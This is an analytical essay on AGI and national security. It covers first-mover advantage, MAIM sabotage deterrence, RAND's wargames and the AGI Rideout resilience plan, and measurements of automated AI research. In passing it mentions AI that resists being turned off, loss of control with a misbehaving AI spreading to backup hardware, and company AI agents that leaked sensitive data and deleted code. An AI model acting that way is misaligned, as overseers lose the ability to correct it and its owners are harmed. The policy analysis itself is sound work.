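The other four problems can arise without a wonder weapon. AGI might gradually change the balance of power, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them. It might teach people with no expertise to make weapons of mass destruction. It might act on its own and resist being turned off. The race to build it might cause a war if governments misjudge how close their rivals are and what they intend. Discussing the gradual changes, Mitre says that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than achieving it first. A wonder weapon would therefore be an exception to this pattern, and Mitre says only that AGI "might" provide one.

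In a later talk, summarized by the research company NSI in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem may make another worse. His own advice is a good example. In remarks that accompany the testimony, he urged the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and to plan for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese breakthrough. The search makes sense because a country can't defend against a weapon it hasn't thought of, but Chinese intelligence officers who learned of it would have trouble telling it apart from an attempt to build the weapon.

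### An advantage that expires

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, makes a version of the argument that doesn't require AGI. It appears in his 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security* and in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both the defense of software and attacks on it. People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, but Danzig thinks the first mover has a "significant but perishable" advantage either way. The first country with these capabilities can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's systems as a deterrent.

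Suppose two countries run much the same software, which has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and one of them gets an AI system that can find 900. It repairs its own networks and tells nobody. Six months later the other country gets an equally good system, finds the same 900 flaws and repairs them too. The first country then loses its lead, though some of the advantage may last for years if it used those six months to hide its own code in the other's networks.

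A temporary advantage may be more dangerous than a lasting one, because a government that expects to lose its advantage within months has a reason to use it before then, whereas one that expects to stay ahead can wait.

Danzig is skeptical of AGI as a concept. He expects AI to be "spiky", advancing quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and he worries that officials use the prospect of AGI as an excuse to put off work they could do now. Teddy Collins, one of his interviewers, saw a different problem while helping to write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Officials would tell him they completely understood AI's importance, then predict that it might make some existing process 30% faster within 18 months.

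### Why rivals might attack first

Aschenbrenner and the commission focused mostly on how the United States could win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang ask what its rivals would do in the meantime. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had chaired the commission, and the intelligence chapter of its 2021 report treated AI as a tool for agencies to adopt. Four years later, he and his co-authors considered AI that improves AI the main danger.

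*Superintelligence Strategy* starts with an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. In its illustration, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies, giving the equivalent of a million researchers. Some company leaders have similar hopes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the paper, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI.

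A recursion would threaten other countries whether or not it went well. If the leading state kept control, it could use its AI to invent weapons that made its rivals defenseless, perhaps even against a nuclear attack. A promise to use the AI peacefully wouldn't reassure them. If the leading state lost control, the AI might endanger everyone, including its allies. A rival could therefore want the project stopped without predicting which would happen.

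Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try to stop the leading state's project. They might begin by spying on it, then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort they could bomb the data center. The targets are hard to protect. A frontier data center contains billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gives off so much heat that its owner can't easily put it underground. The laboratories' security is weak, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

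*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). If every government knows that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, none should think such a bid worthwhile. The paper argues that something like this already exists by default, because major powers can already sabotage each other's projects. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by stating which projects they would attack, agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centers away from cities and letting rivals verify what goes on inside them. It also advises governments against protecting their data centers so heavily that rivals panic.

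They accept much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning about power, but it leads them to reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. A huge government project would be hard to hide, and China would have strong reason to stop it before it succeeded. They don't rule out ever attempting a recursion, but in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* they write that any attempt should be made under careful oversight and not "under extreme competitive pressure".

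### Whether the threat would be believed

Pruet and colleagues had compared the cost of attacking with the harm from a rival's progress. Adding probabilities to that comparison helps to sort out the objections. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a rival's project will lead to a disaster costing D. It thinks sabotage would work with probability s and would cost C, including the risk of starting a war. It should attack if

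s × p × D > C.

Suppose D is 100 and C is 10. If the government is 50% sure of the disaster and 80% sure that sabotage would work, the left side is 40, which is more than C, so the government attacks. If those numbers fall to 15% and 50%, the left side is 7.5, which is less than C, and the government holds back. MAIM works only if the leading state believes its rivals are in the first situation, and most critics give reasons to think the rivals would be in the second.

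Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that p would be high. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argue that one country might never get far ahead. China was only about six months behind when they wrote, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its deterrent. A defender of the paper replied in the comments that a few months' lead can become a very large gap in capability if research accelerates. That is correct as arithmetic, but it makes p depend on a forecast of takeoff speed. Experts disagree about that forecast, and a government would have to risk war without any way to measure p.

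Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI advances gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their paper does set a threshold, an intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from the "AI-assisted" research that laboratories already do.

The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply now that AI research is partly automated. A lab might go from 80% automation to 90% and then 97% without building or announcing anything new. Even a spy working there might not be able to tell which month it passed the threshold.

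Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The generals are vague about how they would respond, but everyone would know if the grid went down. With MAIM, a government might not know whether the event it had threatened to respond to had happened.

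The example also helps their critics. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat, from the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it probably also deters saboteurs from cutting off a data center's power. In the calculation above, C could be far more than 10. This may be the most damaging objection, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer it well.

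Hendrycks and Khoja respond more convincingly to some of the comparisons with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including the ability to identify an attacker and to strike back after being hit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on sabotage before the rival succeeds, so nobody needs to survive a first strike. The victim doesn't need to identify the saboteur either. Repeated training failures slow a laboratory down whoever causes them, and an anonymous saboteur risks less retaliation.

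But this reply lacks much of what made MAD reassuring. Under MAD, a government can safely do nothing as long as its rival also does nothing, but under MAIM it may lose everything if it waits too long. Both sides therefore have a reason to act early and on poor information. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

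Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that the threat of sabotage may not deter the leading state, even if it believes its rivals will attack. Stopping means giving up the program, and the worst that sabotage can do is take the program away, so the state might as well continue.

Suppose that stopping is worth 0 to the leading state and success is worth 50. If sabotage only ruins the training run, failure is also worth about 0, so even a 10% chance of success makes continuing rational. If sabotage also destroys data centers that could have earned money from ordinary customers, failure might be worth −20. With an 80% chance of failure, continuing is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, and the state is better off stopping.

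So the objection by Rehman and colleagues holds against quiet sabotage but is weaker against destruction. This is a problem for MAIM's supporters, because the attacks harsh enough to deter a determined rival are also the most likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

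Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop the race. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refused all inspections and negotiations, others would learn what it intended. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than that MAIM would create stable deterrence. The race would be slower and rivals would have more warning, but they would still have to decide what to do about a state that won't stop.

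Rehman and colleagues also feared that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government doesn't need a doctrine to send saboteurs, but a government that adopts MAIM has to prepare its attacks in advance, by placing agents and hidden code in its rival's laboratories. If the rival finds them, it can't be sure they are only for emergencies.

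Inspections would solve several of these problems, because a government that could see into its rival's data centers would have to guess less. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states toward accepting inspections. That may happen, but until it does, states have to rely on the threat without the information that would make it safe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller developed the case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

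The critics make the stronger argument about deterrence, but they haven't shown that rivals would stay calm. A government could find sabotage too risky to threaten openly and still attempt it in a panic. The case that the first state wins therefore has a weakness however fast research runs, because the more convincing the case is, the more reason rivals have to stop anyone from finishing first.

### Two Moonshots

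RAND has tested how U.S. officials might react to news of a rival's advance in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a "Day After" game called Two Moonshots. According to a companion RAND report, players in these games act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

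The game has two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. Each turn, the players advise the president on how to respond, without knowing whether the Chinese schedule is realistic or the company's claim is true.

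The players' recommendations depended heavily on how much they thought a first-mover advantage would be worth. Those who believed AGI would provide one wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more likely. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

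How much time players thought the government had also depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who pictured a very good office assistant could recommend a study, while someone who pictured a million researchers improving their own successors might think the study would arrive too late.

The game shows that people with the same intelligence reports can reach opposite conclusions about whether to race or negotiate. The players noticed this, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a new AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which nobody in the game could tell them. The game can't show whether a first-mover advantage exists, because the players brought their beliefs about it with them. Predd and colleagues also don't say how many players took each view, so their report doesn't indicate what a real committee would recommend.

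## The case that leads erode and states should prepare to absorb shocks

The players in RAND's game wanted to know whether the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Other writers, many of them at RAND, think it would bring less military power than its owner expected, and for a shorter time. They argue that rivals copy new technology, armed forces take years to use it well, and enemies change how they fight. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would probably help the first country to build it, but thinks the advantage is easy to overstate. If these writers are right, a government has less to gain from racing and should put more effort into preparing to absorb shocks.

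### How rivals copy

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in much the same way. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that the release of o1 had itself revealed the most useful fact, that letting a model reason for longer before answering works at scale. Outsiders had only been able to guess at this before, and now they could spend their money on an approach they knew would succeed.

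Competitors can also copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but a country that is ahead in AI has to stay ahead. It could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or frightening it into permanent submission. They think politicians who talk about winning should admit it if they mean this. They see little chance of a lasting commercial victory either, because customers can switch to whichever model is cheaper or better.

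Some technologies are hard to copy. Leads in stealth aircraft, and in the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, have lasted for decades because these technologies depend on factories and skills that nobody can download. An AI lead based on having more chips should therefore last longer than one based on a clever training method.

The o1 example is less reassuring for automated AI research. OpenAI sold access to o1, so competitors could study it. If a laboratory keeps its best automated researcher for its own use, outsiders can't collect the system's answers and may not know that it exists. They would have to rely on spies, departing employees or their own discoveries. Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up soon after their own AI systems start improving themselves, since returns to research usually diminish. But a follower on the same path can fall further behind for as long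 as progress keeps accelerating, as in Davidson's example of two growing economies.

Copying has already changed which states and groups can threaten each other. The United States had long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but the military analyst Scharre (2026) argues that it won't have a similar advantage in drones and AI, which are cheap enough for smaller states and armed groups to use. Scharre sees the American conflict with Iran as an early example. But most of these groups are using cheap drones and widely available AI, so their success doesn't show that a frontier AI system capable of doing AI research would spread as easily.

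### Why armed forces adopt slowly

Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that Germany later adopted them more systematically. To benefit from a new weapon, an army has to train crews, supply them with fuel and parts, and work out how the weapon fits with everything else it has. Even if AI could design a better tank in an afternoon, most of this work would take just as long. Mazarr similarly points out that after a scientific discovery, someone has to confirm it and then manufacture something that uses it.

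Delays like these help to explain why the balance of power could change slowly even if a laboratory advanced very quickly. The delay is much shorter for software, because a cyber unit can use a newly discovered flaw on the day it receives it, with no factory and little training. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a research lead would quickly produce a better navy, but not to doubt that it would produce a dangerous cyberattack.

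### How enemies adapt

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI would change four contests in war: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus defense. They consider how both sides would use AI in each contest, which keeps them from crediting one side with a new weapon while assuming the other doesn't adapt.

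They analyze quantity and quality with the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War:

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

Numbers are squared in calculating a force's strength because a force with twice as many aircraft fires twice as many shots and also gives the enemy twice as many targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the study, describes 300 autonomous fighters facing 950 simpler drones, with each fighter nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and about 300 of them survive.

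The nine-to-one ratio is roughly the advantage that Germany's Me 262 jet had in 1945 over the American P-51D, a propeller aircraft. By the square law, three P-51Ds for every Me 262 would have cancelled that advantage. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. But Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. A country could buy three of the robotic fighters for about 64% of the price of one J-20.

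A state whose research lead gave it much better aircraft could therefore still lose to a rival with more factories. But the calculation assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy, and a stealthy fighter with long-range missiles might destroy many drones before they could fire back. Heitzenrater and colleagues also think that nine to one is about the largest advantage to expect against a capable opponent. That limit comes from human-designed weapons, so it is weak evidence about what automated research could achieve. Even so, by the same calculation, an aircraft 100 times as lethal would only make up for being outnumbered ten to one.

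AI can help an army find hidden forces by combining satellite images, radar and radio signals much faster than human analysts can. It can also help the side that is hiding. Heitzenrater and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", software that directs decoys, generates fake radio traffic and moves real units when no satellite is overhead. If an army has 50 missile launchers among 950 convincing decoys, an enemy with 200 missiles can expect to hit only ten launchers. But if better AI lets the enemy rule out nine-tenths of the decoys, 145 possible targets remain and it has enough missiles for all of them. The advantage could shift each time one side improves its software.

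War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) had already proposed such machines and explained how they could interfere with an enemy's training data. An army could add signs of forgery to its genuine radio signals so that the enemy never collected clean examples of real ones. Chinese forces are practicing against simpler tricks. Defense One (2025) reported that a Chinese air force drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its exercises in August 2023.

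Heitzenrater and colleagues also note that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Typical cases of an NP-hard problem can still be easy, so this protects the hider less than it seems to. Missing data is a firmer limit, because even a superintelligent system can't analyze information it doesn't have.

The same limit applies to command. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armies with AI to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, rather than run an entire war from one headquarters or let every drone act alone. A unit at a river can see that the bridge is gone, while its headquarters knows that the neighboring division is retreating. Making both more intelligent doesn't give either one the other's information, especially if the enemy is jamming their radios.

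In cyberspace, AI could help defenders more than attackers by writing software with fewer flaws. But an attacker who took over the AI system guarding a network would control much of it. Old software would also remain in use for years, so defenders might benefit well after attackers do.

In all four contests, the study gives the advantage to the armed force that reorganizes best over the one with the most sophisticated algorithm. That is a problem for the United States, which has spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive weapons.

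### The AGI Rideout strategy

If nobody can tell how much a lead will be worth, a government might look for plans that work whether it is worth a lot or a little. Chorev and Predd (2025) use recent history to argue for such plans in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. American officials could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they had mostly failed to plan for the hardest consequences and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want officials to prepare for disruption by AI whether or not they expect the technology to advance quickly.

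Frelinger and Mueller, who both worked on the warfare study, offer such a plan in their April 2026 paper on AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before retaliating. They model their plan on the developments that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. In the 1950s, many American nuclear bombers stood at a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them, so each side had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos reduced this danger by giving both countries a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani defined in an 80,000 Hours interview as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

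The two main parts of AGI Rideout are making the US AI industry harder to disable and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. A single attack can stop a company's work if all its chips are at one site. If the company spreads them over ten sites and keeps copies of its models elsewhere, an attack on one site removes about a tenth of its capacity. The attacker gains less, and the victim has less reason to retaliate in a panic. However, companies may train models less efficiently when their chips are far apart.

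The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review posted online two days after the paper, describes the institutions that Frelinger and Mueller want. A National Intelligence Center for AI would monitor foreign AI development and look for dangerous military uses. A Strategic AI Response Agency would help develop countermeasures quickly, and the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate the work. The plan would also protect key staff. The reviewer doubts Frelinger and Mueller's claim that the plan would be relatively cheap, and worries that new agencies would slow decisions.

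Frelinger and Mueller don't want the United States to race for AGI or to slow its progress. As the reviewer summarizes their argument, they oppose relying on a race because too many things have to go right. The United States has to finish first, benefit quickly and keep its advantage, its rivals have to refrain from attacking, and the disruption to society has to stay manageable. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only 33% of the time. The conditions aren't actually independent, since a very fast takeoff would raise or lower the odds of several at once. Hardened data centers and better defenses would be useful in many of the cases where the race went wrong.

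AGI Rideout rejects slowing down because it is meant to avoid disrupting American technological progress and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible. This approach will not satisfy safety researchers who think a laboratory could lose control of its own system. Backup data centers protect a country from saboteurs, but they might also give a misbehaving AI more hardware to run on.

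The strategy also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centers remain vulnerable to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller want to make them harder to sabotage. A Chinese official might accept that American companies were protecting themselves, or might conclude that the United States was preparing to race without interference.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

The anonymous reviewer's main objection is that nuclear arsenals don't improve themselves. A warhead that survives an attack is as destructive as before, however strong the enemy has become, but an AI system that survives may be obsolete in months if the rival's AI is running a research feedback loop. A country could therefore protect every data center and still only postpone its defeat.

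This objection is weaker if the country also has nuclear weapons, because even an arsenal that hasn't grown can deter a much stronger rival, provided it can survive and reach its targets.

The objection is stronger against the plan for countermeasures. If a rival introduces one new kind of weapon a year and each countermeasure takes four months to develop, the defender is exposed for a third of the time. If the rival introduces one every month, the defender always faces about four weapons it can't yet counter, even if it starts work on each immediately. The defender would need AI nearly as good as the rival's to respond faster. Frelinger and Mueller can therefore reject a race to be first, but their strategy still depends on the United States not falling far behind.

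The Cold War comparison also depends on which period is chosen. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War, but Pruet and colleagues, in OpenAI's paper on international security, find the closest comparison in its first years, when several powerful technologies arrived together and governments had to rethink their security. The forces needed for a secure second strike took years to build. States may not have that long to build defenses against new dangers from AI.

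### Restraint instead of threats

In "Resilient Equilibrium", Mazarr, also at RAND, proposes adding to the defenses a formal commitment by the American and Chinese governments not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities against each other. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks and accidents.

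Mazarr considers this last task, resilience, the most important. He argues that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, which stayed relatively stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. In his view, MAIM would be destabilizing because it requires each side to be ready to strike first. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

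Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. A country's AI might be superhuman at programming while still poor at biology or strategy. The country would then not gain total dominance in any single month, so its rival would never face a last chance to attack. Mazarr expects a series of smaller disasters instead, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

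Mazarr supports this picture with good reasons why discoveries take time to become useful, but he doesn't estimate how strong a research feedback loop would be. Uneven progress could also be dangerous, because early advances in AI research and hacking alone might frighten a rival. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter and could change if a threshold were crossed suddenly.

The promises are the least reliable part of the proposal. A backup power supply is useful whether or not the other side is honest, but a government that keeps its promise not to attack gains nothing if the other side is lying. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to work alone.

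### Resilience as an advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), argues that resilience, which most advocates treat as insurance, could also help a country win. Jackson expects "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures he considered inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. At some companies, AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted code. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

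Jackson argues that the first country to build advanced AI wins a sprint, but then has to run a marathon in which it collects the benefits and suffers the accidents. Success depends on the net benefit over time. Suppose the leader gains 100 units of benefit a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse, which leaves it 60. A more careful rival that starts a year later and loses only 20 keeps 80. Four years after the leader started, both have accumulated 240, and from then on the rival is ahead.

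This is a useful answer to the claim that safety measures only slow a country down, but it holds only if the head start is worth no more than a year of benefits. If starting first lets the leader build better AI and gain 130 a year while still losing 40, it nets 90 a year and the rival never catches up. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest where leads fade, and countries also gain the least from racing in those cases.

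Resilience would matter more to an armed force if accidents spread. A faulty supply program at one base is a nuisance, but if every base used that program, the entire force could be unable to move. An enemy that kept an older system as a backup might then have the stronger force for a few days, even if its AI research lagged.

### Five views of the race

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of five papers on whether competition for AGI would lead to war. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another most clearly about speed.

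Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have or intend. A faster and more open race could shorten this period, and AGI might then help leaders predict events and avoid misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is the problem, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave little time to correct mistakes.

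Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but competition gives laboratories a reason to hide their results. If they do, governments could pass through the ambiguous period quickly without learning anything. Brundage has the better case unless somebody finds a way to make rivals reveal what they are doing.

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that AGI won't free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. An attacker would have to defeat all of these measures without a realistic test. So even a country with a huge economic lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help someone turn a society against itself.

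Karl Mueller, who later co-wrote AGI Rideout, replies in effect that a war could happen even if Fearon is right, because a government might attack if it wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Mueller considers three ways to prevent such an attack. A country can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering its rival something such as transparency or shared technology. Retaliation is difficult when nobody can prove who carried out a cyberattack or killed a scientist. Protection also works against anonymous attackers, which may be why it became central to AGI Rideout.

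Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because military and civilian systems are often the same. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they might have to see military and commercial secrets to find out whether a data center is serving an army or a bank. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

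The cartel could help with weapons, but automated AI research is hard to classify as either military or civilian. A system that designs better AI for a commercial laboratory is civilian by any ordinary definition, but the next model it designs could be useful to an army as soon as it is finished.

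## How fast automated research would run compared with defense institutions

Safety researchers mostly forecast when AI will have a given capability, while military planners mostly forecast when their forces will be able to use it. These dates can be many years apart, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects the Navy of 2035 to look much like today's could both be right.

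Suppose a new submarine sensor takes six years to invent and twelve years to put into service. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the sensor enters service after 12.6 years instead of 18, a reduction of 30%. Now suppose a cyber tool takes 26 weeks to develop and one week to deploy. With the same speed-up, it is ready after 3.6 weeks instead of 27, a reduction of almost 90%.

The two groups contradict each other only when someone infers one timescale from the other. For example, a planner might assume that a takeoff can't matter soon because weapons take a decade to build, or a researcher might assume that a country with superintelligence would have a superior navy within months. The Los Alamos scientists had warned that science might advance faster than defense planning. By late 2026, independent evaluators had started to measure how fast AI research was speeding up.

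### A workshop that brought the camps together

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on automated AI research with participants from frontier AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. Their co-authors include Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Sayash Kapoor, a prominent advocate of the view that AI is a "normal technology", also took part.

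The participants kept misunderstanding each other because they pictured automation differently, so the report sets out four scenarios. In the "explosion", AI takes over more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold, and then a thousandfold. Any task that AI can't do at first soon stops being an obstacle. In the "fizzle", AI also takes over the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one, and progress levels off early (in the takeoff models' terms, r is below 1).

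The third scenario is named after Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, however good the AI becomes. In the "expanding pie" scenario, AI keeps taking over tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might then go very quickly with people still central to it.

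The workshop's most useful finding is that new evidence may not settle which scenario is right, because skeptics of an intelligence explosion and people who expect one can both explain away almost anything that happens before the end. At the time, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people expecting an explosion could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. When AI automates more tasks, people expecting an explosion see momentum, and skeptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

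There was still broad agreement that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for now. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise" because research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside it. This gives defense ministries a reason to prepare before they have proof.

The participants also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would be good at anything else. Some thought it obviously would, while others expected a delay as companies gathered data for each new field. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to how much data a system needs to learn a new task and how much real-world trial and error it requires. A system that learns from very few examples and can practice in simulation might be useful to a military almost at once. If it needs thousands of real sonar recordings, the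 military would have to collect them first, and the PLA's researchers already complain that they lack such data.

### The laboratories' own warning

A year after the workshop, many people inside the companies thought the question was urgent. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026), they wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

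The statement had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The statement contains no data, but these people see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders don't, so their opinion is some evidence. They may also benefit if investors think their companies are close to a breakthrough.

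Analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, broke the letter into three claims and assessed each one. They found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, though with a lot of uncertainty. The claims that automation would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments. The analysts couldn't rule out either of these two claims and thought some preparation was justified.

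The evidence for the first claim is separate for software engineering and research taste. In engineering, the length of tasks that AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. For taste, the evidence is a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for the humans. Two people are a very small comparison group, and the problem had a measurable score, which many research problems lack.

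IFP also found evidence against a speed-up in independent tests by Epoch AI, which showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. Both findings could be true if progress sped up then and continued at the new pace. In that case, a human discovery caused the acceleration, and the effects of AI doing research were not yet visible in public results.

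IFP's version of pacing would slow research down and speed adoption up. Once automated research passed a threshold of serious risk, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to making the research safer or getting existing AI into wider use. This is roughly what a defense planner worried about falling behind the technology should want.

### Measurements of the speed-up

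Early measurements covered individual programmers. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. The true gain could be much higher, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

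Companies have more direct examples. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that its GPT-5.5 model had helped optimize the chips it runs on, and that one of the model's changes increased its text generation speed by more than 20%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is a small research feedback loop, since the same chips can then do more AI work. But companies naturally publicize their successes, and one improvement doesn't indicate how hard the next will be to find.

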